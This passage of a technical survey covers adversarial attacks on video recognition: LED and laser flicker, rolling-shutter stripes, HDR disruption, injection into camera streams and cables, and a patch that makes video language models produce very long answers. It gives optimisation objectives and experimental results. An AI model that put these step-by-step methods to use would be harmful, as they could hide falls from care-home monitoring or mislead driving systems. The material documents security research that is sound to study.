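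They tested the attack on Kinetics-400, a collection of about 275,000 videos of 400 human actions, and left out videos that the model already misclassified. For the universal sequences, they used about 20,000 videos to compute the flicker and 5,000 others to test it. Besides I3D, they attacked three smaller models that take 16-frame clips. The table gives the average offset as a share of the full brightness range.

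| Sequence computed for | Model | Fooling rate | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% |
| All videos of one action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| All videos | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| All videos, any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% |
| All videos | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% |
| All videos | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% |
| All videos | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% |

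The faint flicker in the first two rows requires a finished recording. A universal sequence can run on a live feed, but its average offset is 40 or more on a scale of 0 to 255, which is large enough for people to see.

Strong flicker of any kind also causes many errors. With offsets capped at 20 percent of the range, a random sequence that jumped between the two extreme values fooled I3D on 48 percent of videos, while the optimised sequence fooled it on 93 percent. Optimisation therefore accounts for only about half of the universal attack's success. The attack also partly transferred to other models. At the same cap, sequences computed on one of the three smaller models fooled the other two on 56 to 75 percent of videos, 12 to 17 points more than the best random flicker.

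### The same flicker from a lamp

To reproduce the flicker in a room, Pony and colleagues used a colour LED bulb controlled by a computer over Wi-Fi. They set its normal brightness to about half the maximum so that it could brighten for the sequence's positive offsets and dim for its negative ones. They also corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's response to them. Smooth sequences suited the bulb better because it takes time to brighten and dim. The camera recorded 25 frames a second, and I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second.

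In one version of the test, the researchers filmed a person ironing and computed a sequence for that recording that worked from any starting frame. They then played the sequence through the bulb in a similar scene, with the person standing in a different place and wearing different clothes. I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing", with a delay because a 90-frame clip takes 3.6 seconds to fill. Another version used a universal sequence and needed no recording of the scene.

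Pony and colleagues published videos of both versions but no success rate, and the 83.1 percent from the digital test does not measure the lamp's performance. A lamp also only approximates the formula, because it brightens a white wall more than a dark jacket, while the digital attack adds the same amount to both.

### How a sensor turns flicker into stripes

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the sensor one after another. A global shutter exposes all rows at once. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a driving camera with 1,088 rows. Each row starts 30 microseconds after the one above, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. People stop noticing flicker between 50 and 90 flashes a second. A lamp that flashes 300 times a second therefore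 looks steady to people, but it leaves about ten bright bands in every frame of video shot at 30 frames a second.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used these bands to make a classifier output a label of their choice. Their model of the picture gives the value of the pixel in column x and row y:

I(x, y) = A(x, y) + B(x, y) · g(y)

g(y) = (1/tₑ) · ∫ f(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + tₑ

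A is the picture under the room's own light, and B is what the attacker's lamp adds at full power. The signal f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, between 0 and 1. Row y collects light for the exposure time tₑ, starting at t_y, and g(y) is the lamp's average brightness during that period. Suppose a pixel has the value 85 without the lamp and 160 with the lamp at full power, so B is 75. If the lamp is at full power for half of the row's exposure and off for the rest, the value is 85 + 0.5 × 75 = 122.5, before the camera's later corrections.

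### From stripes to an LED signal

The formula has a gradient, so an optimiser can work backwards from the classifier's output to the lamp:

1. The attacker photographs the object twice, once in the room's light and once with the LEDs also at full power. Subtracting the pictures gives B.
2. A program represents the signal as a list of red, green and blue brightness values. Each value lasts as long as the camera takes to read one row, because faster changes would only average out.
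3. The program shifts the list by a random number of rows, since the lamp and the camera are not synchronised. It also rotates and enlarges the object and varies its brightness and colours slightly.
4. It calculates the striped picture, runs the classifier and adjusts the signal to make the chosen label more likely. Then it repeats the process from step 3.

Sayles and colleagues played the signal on a pair of LEDs, which a small controller switched on and off rapidly to produce intermediate brightness levels. They photographed the scene with a Samsung Galaxy S7, which reads a row in about 10 microseconds. Because their software shrank every 12 rows into one, they held each value of the signal for 120 microseconds.

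The tests used individual photographs and targeted ResNet-101, an image classifier. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84 percent of 167 photographs taken from varying angles and distances. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72 percent of 194 photographs. Without the attack, it labelled all the comparison photographs correctly.

The attacker cannot make the classifier give every wrong label, because each stripe runs across the whole picture in a single translucent colour. Sayles and colleagues first ran a short untargeted attack to find labels the stripes could produce. Even among these, success varied widely in simulation. The classifier labelled a mug as perfume in 99 percent of cases but as a pill bottle in only 23 percent.

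### Exposure, ambient light and distance

Pony and colleagues exploit change between frames, so their attack needs a model that combines frames but should work with any type of shutter. The stripes come from change within a frame, so they require a rolling shutter but can fool a model that processes one frame at a time.

Exposure time matters far more for stripes, because a longer exposure spreads each flash over more rows. In a separate test of exposure settings, Sayles and colleagues reached a success rate of about 94 percent at 1/750 of a second and shorter, but the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. Given the driving camera's row timing, a very short flash reaches about 17 rows at 1/2000 of a second and 133 at 1/250. A sign 75 centimetres high and 20 metres away covers about 150 rows of that camera, so at the longer exposure the flash would light nearly the whole sign.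 The slower flicker holds each colour for an entire frame, so it has no stripes to blur, although a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might cancel some of the flicker.

Bright ambient light weakens both attacks, as it did the EvilEye screen. Sayles and colleagues could not find one signal that worked over a wide range of light levels, so they prepared several and proposed switching between them. They expected the attack to suit dim or controlled indoor settings, such as a home where the attacker has taken over a smart bulb.

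Stripes lose detail with distance, as printed patterns do. In simulation, the attack worked until the object shrank to about a tenth of the picture. For the slower flicker, the distance between the lamp and the scene probably matters more than the distance to the camera, but Pony and colleagues did not measure either.

### Stripes on moving video

Aiming a laser into the lens avoids part of the problem with ambient light. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used this method to produce stripes in the images from seven cameras with rolling shutters, including a Google Nest and an iPhone 7, but it failed on one with a global shutter. They could not see the camera's output, so they did not control where the stripes fell. The stripes also drift from frame to frame if the laser's frequency is not a multiple of the frame rate.

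Köhler and colleagues recorded real stripes in a dark enclosure and used software to overlay them on driving and surveillance videos. With 750 laser pulses a second and an exposure of 200 microseconds, the stripes hid 82 percent of objects from SSD, a fast detector, and 51 percent from Faster R-CNN. The experiment tested the stripes on moving scenes, but not whether an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a moving camera.

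Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe, a system that keeps stripes on a sign in the camera's image as a car approaches. It lights the sign with LEDs and repeats the signal exactly once per frame, so the stripes do not roll. A roadside laser rangefinder measures the distance to the car, and the controller stretches the signal as the sign grows in the picture. To choose which wrong label the sign gets, the attacker must also clip a sensor onto the camera's power cable to detect when each frame starts.

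They drove past a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour in normal daylight. Without timing control, the stripes made a sign classifier wrong in 54.5 percent of frames on average, but the wrong label kept changing. With timing control, the rate was 81.5 percent, and with the cable sensor the classifier output "priority road" in 83.2 percent of frames. These figures are for an attacker with full access to the classifier. Random stripes had almost no effect, so this attack needed the optimised pattern, unlike the one with the room lamp.

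They found no clear change at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. However, direct sunlight could overwhelm the LEDs, and the system can follow only one car at a time. The study also didn't test whether a driving system would act on the classifier's output. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes similar difficulties with a laser attack on traffic lights, which can make a model read red as green but requires the attacker to track the car and synchronise with its camera.

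### Disturbing the camera's own processing

Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture both bright and dark areas, a method called high dynamic range (HDR). Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupted HDR with a flashlight pulsing 120 times a second, which can add much more light to one exposure than to another. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the camera's software, and doesn't use an optimiser to design the pulses.

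The researchers tested seven cameras indoors from two metres away. Half of the iPhone 16 Pro's frames and a third of those from a Wyze home camera were at least 80 percent darker under the pulses than under a steady light of equal strength. These figures overstate the effect, because the steady light itself brightened the scene. The Wyze picture had a median brightness of 9.0 under the pulses, 11.2 with no flashlight and 68.2 in steady light. Still, the pulses triggered the Wyze camera's spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, while steady and randomly timed light never did. Some other cameras produced brighter pictures instead. One camera without HDR also darkened by at least half in more than a quarter of its frames, so the merging of exposures does not fully explain the darkening.

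In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and nearly disappeared in daylight. Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, but only in a parked car, with the flashlight three metres away. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23 percent of frames, and the display stopped showing a planned or blocked path.

Electromagnetic interference can alter the picture without any light. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) describes signals that enter the camera's circuits wirelessly and disrupt the transfer of pixel data, causing missing pixels and coloured strips. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced rainbow-like bands in images from CMOS sensors, the type most cameras use, and found that the bands caused serious errors in object detectors.

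The evidence for tracking in moving video comes from simulation. Bouzidi and colleagues added optimised colour stripes to street footage of pedestrians for three frames at a time. HOTA, a combined score for detection and identity, fell by about 6 points on three of the five trackers tested, by 9 on MeMOTR and by 16 on MOTR.

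## The same perturbation added to every digital frame

An attacker with access to the network or the receiving computer can change any pixel value exactly, without the limits that printers, lenses and daylight impose on physical attacks. On a live feed, though, the attacker has to prepare the change before the frames arrive. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Shasha Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019; preprint 2018) describes how to do this against an action recogniser.

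The attacker knows the classifier's weights and training data, and either intercepts the video on its way to the classifier or has already installed malicious software there. The attacker wants to hide one activity, such as an elderly person falling in a care home, while the system still recognises everything else.

An attacker who played an old recording to the system instead would have to run it on every camera for most of the day, because they don't know when or where someone will fall. Staff might then notice people who are not in the building, or the wrong weather outside. If the attacker delayed the live feed briefly, they could see the activity first and perturb only the frames that show it. The perturbation would no longer have to be universal, but the attacker would have to compute it within the delay and still would not know where the classifier's clips begin.

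### Hiding one activity and preserving the rest

Li and colleagues tested the attack on C3D, which reads clips of 16 frames, using two collections of videos. UCF-101 contains 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 activities, such as archery and bowling, and Jester contains short clips of 27 hand gestures. Without an attack, C3D correctly labelled 91.8 percent of the UCF-101 clips and 90.0 percent of the Jester clips.

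Li and colleagues did not optimise the pixels of the perturbation directly. They trained a second neural network, called a generator, to produce them:

1. The generator receives a list of 100 random numbers and turns it into a perturbation of 16 frames, the same size as a C3D clip. Its last layer keeps every value between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies the result by 10, so no pixel value changes by more than 10 out of 255.
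2. The program adds the perturbation to a batch of training clips and runs C3D on them.
3. It computes how C3D's scores would change with each weight of the generator, and adjusts the generator to make the attack work better. C3D's own weights stay frozen.
4. It repeats this with new clips. Once training ends, the attacker saves a perturbation and needs neither network during the attack.

The setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make realistic pictures while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Here C3D replaces the second network and is not updated during training.

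The generator's objective has two parts. With p as the perturbation, it is:

minimise: λ · Σ over target clips of −log(1 − Q(x + p)) + Σ over other clips of −log Q(x + p)

Q is C3D's score for the correct activity, between 0 and 1. A clip of the target activity adds 2.3 to the total if its score is 0.9, but only 0.1 if the perturbation lowers the score to 0.1. Any other clip adds 0.1 at a score of 0.9 and 2.3 at a score of 0.1. The weight λ sets how much hiding the target activity matters compared with keeping the other activities correctly classified, and Li and colleagues usually set it to 1.

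The other activities have about a hundred times as many clips as the target activity and could easily dominate the training. Li and colleagues therefore used only a tenth of the other activities' clips and filled half of every batch with clips of the target activity.

In the UCF-101 tests, the target activity was applying lipstick. An ordinary universal perturbation, trained without the second part of the objective, made C3D misclassify 84.01 percent of the lipstick clips, but it also left only 45.2 percent of the other clips with the right label. C3D labelled cycling as a golf swing and a crawling baby as someone cutting food in a kitchen. Because the perturbation runs all day, such errors could reveal the attack.

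With the two-part objective, C3D misclassified 84.49 percent of the lipstick clips and labelled 88.03 percent of the others correctly, less than four points below its accuracy without an attack. Preserving the other activities therefore did not make the attack less effective on the target. A difference of half a point on the target means little, because the UCF-101 test set averages only about 37 videos per activity. Li and colleagues report similar results for other target activities in UCF-101 but give no figures.

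Any wrong label satisfies the objective. In one of the researchers' examples, C3D labelled the lipstick clip as applying eye make-up, which is a minor error. An attacker who wants to hide a fall needs a label that fits the scene and raises no alarm. Li and colleagues point out that an operator watching a baseball game may notice if the system labels a batter as applying make-up.

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) later described a universal perturbation for still images that also lets the attacker choose the wrong label. It makes a network classify one category of object as another, for example ostriches as German shepherds, while limiting the effect on other categories such as jellyfish.

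### The boundary effect

The rates above assume that the attacker knows where each clip begins, which is unrealistic on a live feed. Suppose the attacker adds perturbation frames 1 to 16 to video frames 1 to 16 and then starts again from perturbation frame 1. The classifier, however, happens to read video frames 6 to 21 as one clip:

| Video frame | 6 | 7 | … | 16 | 17 | … | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
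| Position in the classifier's clip | 1 | 2 | … | 11 | 12 | … | 16 |
| Perturbation frame added | 6 | 7 | … | 16 | 1 | … | 5 |

Every frame in this clip carries a pattern made for a different position, and the sequence jumps from perturbation frame 16 back to frame 1 in the middle of the clip. C3D combines neighbouring frames, so the attack works less well when the patterns are out of order. Li and colleagues call this the boundary effect.

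In one lipstick video, of all the possible shifts from 0 to 15 frames, the perturbation fooled C3D only at shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 15. A shift of 15 works because the perturbation repeats every 16 frames, so it is the same as a shift of one frame in the other direction. The shift of 5 used as an example in the table would have failed on this video.

More varied training videos do not solve the problem. Li and colleagues had already trained on clips taken from every possible starting frame, which prepares the perturbation for any video content. But the classifier still receives the end of one copy of the perturbation followed by the start of the next, and the generator was not trained on that sequence.

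Their remedy was to include those sequences. Between the generator and C3D, they inserted a step that moves the perturbation by some number of frames and puts the frames pushed off one end back at the other. They then added up the two-part objective over all 16 shifts:

minimise: Σ over shifts s of [λ · Σ over target clips of −log(1 − Q(x + shift(p, s))) + Σ over other clips of −log Q(x + shift(p, s))]

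The resulting cyclic perturbation can loop on a live feed, and the generator trained on every sequence of 16 consecutive frames in the loop. On the lipstick video, the perturbation fooled C3D at every shift.

Over the whole UCF-101 test set, the average success rate for the target activity across all shifts rose from 68.26 to 84 percent. The share of other activities that C3D labelled correctly also rose, from 84.19 to 87.52 percent. The older version did slightly better when the perturbation lined up exactly with the clips, because it had been trained for only that case.

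The gain was larger on Jester. With "sliding hand right" as the target gesture, the average success rate rose from 52.42 to 85.14 percent, while C3D's accuracy on the other gestures stayed at about 81 to 82 percent. Timing probably matters more on Jester because its gestures differ mainly in how the hand moves.

The cyclic perturbation changes each pixel by at most about 4 percent of the brightness range, so it is much fainter than the universal flicker that Pony and colleagues later computed with random shifts. Changing every pixel separately gives the attacker far more freedom than applying a single tint per frame, but it requires control of the digital data.

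### One image for every frame

On UCF-101, the 16 frames of the cyclic perturbation looked much alike, so Li and colleagues tried a constant perturbation. The generator produced a single image, and the program copied it into all 16 frames. This avoids the boundary effect without any special training, and the attacker has only one small image to store or send.

The table compares this version with the others. The rates for the fixed 16-frame sequence and the cyclic one are averages over all shifts.

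| Target activity | Perturbation | Target activity misclassified | Other activities correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Applying lipstick | Fixed 16-frame sequence | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| Applying lipstick | Cyclic | 84% | 87.52% |
| Applying lipstick | Constant | 87.58% | 83.37% |
| Sliding hand right | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| Sliding hand right | Fixed 16-frame sequence | 52.42% | 82.36% |
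| Sliding hand right | Cyclic | 85.14% | 81.03% |
| Sliding hand right | Constant | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| Shaking hand | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| Shaking hand | Cyclic | 79.03% | Unclear |
| Shaking hand | Constant | 70.92% | 54.83% |

One entry is unclear because the paper gives 57.78 percent first as the fixed sequence's success rate on the target gesture and later as the cyclic version's accuracy on the other gestures. It also swaps the two cyclic rates for lipstick when comparing them with the constant version.

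The constant perturbation hid lipstick more often than the cyclic one but did more damage to recognition of the other activities. The two training runs probably struck different balances between hiding lipstick and leaving the other activities recognisable. A constant perturbation is a special case of a cyclic one, so an ideal optimiser would never do worse with the cyclic version.

### Appearance and motion

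A constant perturbation leaves the pixel differences between consecutive frames unchanged, except where pixels reach the ends of the scale at 0 or 255. If a pixel goes from 100 to 110 and the perturbation adds 6 to both frames, it goes from 106 to 116, which is still a difference of 10. A model that used only these differences would give almost the same output with and without the attack.

C3D's output changed in 87.58 percent of the lipstick clips, which suggests it recognises this activity largely from how single frames look, such as a face with a hand near the mouth. Li and colleagues argue that appearance is generally the dominant information in UCF-101, so a model can do well on it without extracting much about motion. The perturbations support this, since the cyclic one for UCF-101 hardly changed from frame to frame, while those for Jester changed visibly.

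The two Jester gestures fit the same explanation. "Sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right" and has the same motion, so a change in appearance alone can turn one into the other. "Shaking hand" has no such similar gesture, and the constant perturbation did about eight points worse on it than the cyclic one.

Still, the constant perturbation fooled C3D on most of the clips of shaking hands. A static pattern can disturb the features a network uses to calculate motion, so the experiment does not cleanly separate motion from appearance. It also covers only three target activities and one model.

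The attack on this gesture was also far less selective. C3D labelled only 54.83 percent of the other gestures correctly, down from 89.9 percent. Li and colleagues call this result reasonable, but they rejected the ordinary universal perturbation on UCF-101 because it left 45.2 percent correct, which is not much worse. An attacker who wants to hide an activity defined by its motion may have to accept many conspicuous errors on other activities.

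Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also print a constant perturbation on transparent foil and put the foil on the lens. They did not try this. The pattern would lose nearly all its fine detail, as the lens stickers had shown.

### Transfer from a surrogate video model

Li and colleagues needed C3D's weights, which an intruder on a surveillance network may not have. In 2022, Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, replaced the trained generator with a short formula. Graphics programmers use such formulas, known as procedural noise, to draw natural-looking textures. One of the two versions tested uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern P:

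N(x, y, t) = Σ from ℓ = 0 to Λ of P(2^ℓ · x/λx, 2^ℓ · y/λy, 2^ℓ · t/λt)

perturbation at (x, y, t) ∝ sin(2πφ · N(x, y, t))

Here x and y are the pixel's position and t is the frame number. The wavelengths λx, λy and λt set how quickly the pattern changes across the picture, down the picture and over time. Each term of the sum adds a layer with detail twice as fine as the last, up to layer Λ, and φ controls how often the values rise and fall. The attacker chooses only these five parameters, instead of a value for every pixel in the clip. The second version, based on Gabor noise, has three parameters.

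Xie and colleagues chose the numbers using a surrogate model and 500 public videos. For each candidate setting, a program adds the noise to the videos at random shifts in time and measures how much it changes the values inside the surrogate's layers. Particle swarm optimisation, the search method that also found the translucent strip for lenses, then looks for settings that change those values more. Xie and colleagues targeted the inner layers because different models tend to compute similar features there, even if their final layers differ. The random shifts, like the cyclic training, prevent the boundary effect.

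In the main test, the surrogate was a C3D model and the 500 videos came from HMDB51, another collection of human action videos. The targets were C3D and I3D models that classified UCF-101 videos or detected anomalies such as accidents and shootings in surveillance footage. No pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Perturbation | C3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, surveillance footage |
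|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 10.2% | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| Procedural noise with random settings | 43.2% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Cyclic perturbation of Li and colleagues | 80.2% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| Optimised Perlin noise | 82.6% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| Optimised Gabor noise | 85.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

I3D is the better test of transfer because the C3D target has the same design as the surrogate. The cyclic perturbation lost about 26 points on UCF-101 when the target changed from C3D to I3D, while the optimised noise lost less than three. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Li and colleagues designed the cyclic perturbation to fool a model on one activity without affecting the others.

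Procedural noise with random settings already fooled both models on 40 to 53 percent of videos, so about half of the effect comes from the type of pattern.

Xie and colleagues also made perturbations on each of five models, including C3D and I3D, and tested them on the other four. On UCF-101, the transfer rates ranged from 81.2 to 97.4 percent, counting only videos on which the perturbation fooled the surrogate, the model used to make it. If a perturbation fools the surrogate on 85 percent of videos and also fools the target on 90 percent of those, the attacker can be sure of fooling the target on only 76.5 percent of all videos.

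A test with students showed that a bound on pixel values is a poor guide to what people see. Each student compared ten pairs of videos and marked those that looked different. They noticed a difference in 14 of 386 pairs with the optimised noise, or 3.6 percent, and in 7 of 354 pairs that were identical copies. In a separate round with the perturbation of Li and colleagues, they noticed a difference in 304 of 356 pairs, or 85.4 percent. Li and colleagues had described their perturbation as nearly imperceptible, and its cap of 10 is only slightly higher than that of the optimised noise. Procedural noise is smooth over space and time, which probably explains most of the difference in visibility.

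The noise disrupts the recognition of every activity, a drawback that the two-part objective was meant to avoid. This fills the system's log with errors, even though people watching the screen may see nothing wrong.

### Universal perturbations from photographs

In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) computed their perturbation without using any video. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-101, a classifier for still images, then added the perturbation to videos given to models they had not used to compute it.

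An image model has no sense of time, so Kim and colleagues built the time dimension into the objective. The perturbation has 32 frames. For each photograph x, the program compares the lists of feature values that the image model computes for differently perturbed copies:

minimise: Σ over k of Sim(F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ)) + Σ over j of Sim(F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ))

F gives the image model's features, and Sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. δₙ is frame n of the perturbation. The first sum makes the perturbed picture look different from the original to the model. It compares the perturbed picture with four copies of the original that contain random noise ηₖ. The noise keeps the optimiser from fitting too closely to the training photographs. The second sum makes neighbouring frames look different from each other by comparing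 frame n with the frames one and two places before and after it.

In an ordinary video, consecutive frames have very similar features. This perturbation makes those features dissimilar, so a video model in effect receives a rapid series of different pictures.

Kim and colleagues tested six models trained on Kinetics-400 and six trained on UCF-101, capping the perturbation at 16 out of 255, twice the cap used by Xie and colleagues. On average, the Kinetics models misclassified 79.31 percent of the perturbed videos and the UCF-101 models 51.96 percent. The error rates on clean videos were 28.6 percent for Kinetics and 9.6 percent for UCF-101, so the attack added about 51 and 42 percentage points. The attack's success rate ranged from 67 to 93 percent across the Kinetics models.

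An adapted older method also used an image model but did not push neighbouring frames apart. It reached 65.90 and 30.48 percent. Most of the improvement probably comes from the changes over time, though the random noise in the first sum may have contributed. Perturbations made on video models generally transferred less well than the one made from photographs. One made on a video model trained on UCF-101 fooled the Kinetics models on 70.88 percent of videos.

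The order and timing of the frames mattered little. Success stayed about the same when Kim and colleagues shifted the perturbation by up to eight frames. They also repeated the 32 frames to cover 64-frame clips, and a perturbation of just two alternating frames worked comparably well. Two alternating images are almost as convenient as one constant image for an attacker on a live feed, and they change the differences between frames, which a constant image does not.

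### Injection into a working camera link

Most of these tests added the perturbation to stored files. Xie and colleagues also ran the attack on a network of three computers. The first sent video as a surveillance camera would, and the second received and analysed it. The third intercepted the unencrypted stream, decoded each frame, added noise prepared earlier, recompressed the video and sent it on.

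The attack changed the activity label in 44 of 50 runs and defeated the anomaly detector in 49 of 50. Each set of 50 runs combined only five videos with ten perturbations, so the runs were not independent. In one example, a road accident that had triggered high anomaly scores received scores near zero under attack. Processing took 14 to 17 milliseconds per frame on the activity videos, fast enough for a live feed at 30 frames a second.

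The test also shows that the noise can survive compression applied after the attacker adds it, although compression preserves smooth patterns better than fine-grained ones. But the attack depends on the stream being unencrypted. If it were encrypted, the attacker would have to change the frames before the camera encrypts them or after the server decrypts them.

An attacker can also add the perturbation at the camera cable inside a robot or a car. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put a small single-board computer between a USB camera and the computer running an object detector. The device reads each raw frame, adds a universal perturbation and appears to the detector's computer as an ordinary camera. The attacker therefore needs to reach the cable but not to break into the computer. Wu and colleagues add that a manufacturer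 could build the same function into a camera before selling it.

The perturbation targets YOLO, and computing it requires the model's weights. It raises the confidence of all candidate boxes, so the detector outputs many false objects. The attacker can also reverse the objective to remove boxes instead. A second version of the objective also rewards small boxes, since more of them fit in the picture without overlapping.

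Wu and colleagues found that a common training method made the false boxes jump from place to place between rounds. Each optimiser step was so large that it undid part of the previous one. They reduced the step size by a fixed percentage after every round, and the boxes settled. Earlier researchers could easily have missed the problem because they measured average precision, which is close to zero whether a detector finds nothing or fills the picture with false boxes.

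They trained the perturbation on driving videos from one map of the CARLA simulator, with a cap of 8 out of 255, and tested it on all seven maps. The detector output an average of 346 boxes on the training map and between 25 and 100 on the other six. An older method without the shrinking steps produced at most about three boxes on any map. The new perturbation thus works on scenery it was not trained on, but it produces less than a third as many false boxes there.

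All these figures come from simulated video and software. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the device on the cable but gave no success rates for it, so they showed only that the hardware can deliver a perturbation to a running detector. They also tried updating the perturbation once per frame, which ran at 12.44 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for their video at 10 frames a second. The small computer on the cable is probably far too slow for this, but a constant perturbation only requires it to add a stored image.

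### Very long answers from video language models

Some newer systems pass video to a language model and ask it questions, such as whether a driver should take over from the car. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take more time. Tang, Dai and colleagues exploited this in *VIDDoS* (March 2026) with a universal perturbation that makes a model write hundreds of tokens when one word would be enough.

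The perturbation is a 96-by-96-pixel patch that replaces the same region in every frame, usually the bottom right corner. The attacker needs the model's weights and optimises the patch in advance on public videos. The objective has three parts. The first makes the model more likely to write long, repetitive text, with extra weight on the first few tokens because these determine whether it starts repeating itself. The second lowers the probability that the answer begins with "Yes", "No" or the token that ends the answer. The third lowers the probability of that end token over the next few steps.

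Tang and colleagues tested three small open models and limited each answer to 512 tokens. The table shows their results on BDDX, a collection of driving videos.

| Model | Tokens without attack | Tokens with patch | Time without attack | Time with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s |

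The abstract describes the delay as more than 15 times the normal one, but 15 is roughly the number of seconds added for Qwen3-VL, whose answers took almost a hundred times as long as usual.

Two older attacks that spread faint noise over the picture had almost no effect. On the same videos, they led Qwen3-VL to produce 2.4 and 5.2 tokens. Tang and colleagues give two reasons. Video language models read only a sample of the frames, so a perturbation fitted to particular frames is lost if the model skips them. The models then compress the sampled frames into a shorter list of features, partly by averaging neighbouring values in space and time.

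Averaging weakens faint noise in particular. If the noise changes four neighbouring values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the average change is zero. An optimiser can choose changes that do not cancel, but under a cap of 8 the average change cannot exceed 8. A patch that replaces the pixels can change all four values by 100, which makes the average change 100. The patch is also in every frame, so the model receives it whichever frames it samples.

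Sampling cannot remove noise that is identical in every frame, however, which leaves the averaging and the small size of the change as explanations when the perturbation is constant. Tang and colleagues did not test these separately. In a direct comparison on Qwen3-VL, faint added noise produced 2.0 tokens and the replacement patch 172.6. The paper describes this noise as a change to the patch, so the replacement patch's advantage may come more from the strength of the change than from its concentration in one area. The patch produced more tokens, 371.4, when the model read 8 frames instead of 16. The researchers suggest that a model with less information about change over time relies more on the content of each frame.

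Faint noise may still harm video language models, even though it failed here. Tang and colleagues only tried to make a model write a long text instead of "Yes", which may require a much larger change inside the model than making it answer "No". The patch lacks the main advantage of faint perturbations, because a person watching the video can see it. Shrinking the patch to 48 by 48 pixels cut the answer to 94.5 tokens.

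The size of the effect is uncertain too. For what appears to be the same model and set of videos, the paper reports 394.6 tokens in the main test, 172.6 in the comparison of patch designs and 487.25 in a test of random sampling. The patches or settings must have differed, but all three figures are far above the normal two tokens.

On a live feed, the delays can accumulate. Tang and colleagues simulated a driving assistant that must finish each answer before starting on the next question. If each answer takes 10 seconds and a new question arrives every 2 seconds, the first answer comes 10 seconds after its question, the second 18 and the third 26. A driver needs about 2.7 seconds to regain control, according to earlier work they cite, so even the first answer would arrive too late to help. An assistant that only has to answer "yes" or "no" could avoid most of the delay by stopping after a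 few tokens, though the answer might then be useless.

The patch generalised well between similar scenes. After it was computed for LLaVA-NeXT on BDDX, it made the model generate an average of 486.55 tokens on D²-City, another collection of driving videos, but only 63 on general videos. The test used the same model throughout, so it does not show whether an attacker without the weights could compute the patch on a surrogate model.

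## Perturbations computed for one recorded video

An attacker who has a finished recording can fit the perturbation to that one video, so a much smaller change is enough. The flicker that Pony and colleagues computed for single videos is an example. The attacker can also choose which frames to change, because all of them are available at once. These attacks suit footage that a model analyses after filming, such as a clip uploaded to a website with automatic screening.

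### Altering only a few frames

Wei and colleagues wanted to fool a recurrent action recogniser while changing as few frames as possible. With full access to the weights, an optimiser minimises:

λ · Σ over frames t of ‖Eₜ‖₂ − log(1 − p)

Eₜ is the change to frame t, ‖Eₜ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The second term is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1, so minimising it lowers p. The weight λ controls how much the size of the change matters.

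The first term, called the ℓ2,1 norm, adds up the length of the perturbation in each frame, which keeps most frames almost unchanged. Suppose the optimiser has already changed one frame by a length of 10 and could also change a second frame by 0.1. The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation would rise from 10 to √(100 + 0.01), or about 10.0005, so an ordinary penalty on that length would barely discourage the extra change. The sum of lengths would rise from 10 to 10.1, an increase 200 times as large. The optimiser therefore changes another frame only if that lowers the second term enough to outweigh the increase in the first.

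The resulting changes were largest in the early frames and shrank almost to zero towards the end. An error that enters the recurrent network's memory at frame 5 can still affect the label at frame 30. In one example, the model labelled a video of a crawling baby as someone playing basketball. It also mislabelled the last 20 frames, which were practically unaltered.

To measure how far an error carries, Wei and colleagues allowed changes only in the first few frames of each 40-frame video.

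| Frames altered, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The last column most likely gives the average change over the altered frames only, on a scale of 0 to 255. If so, when the attacker alters a single frame, that frame changes by less than 1 percent of the scale on average. This is still 28 times as large as the average change when the attacker can alter every frame.

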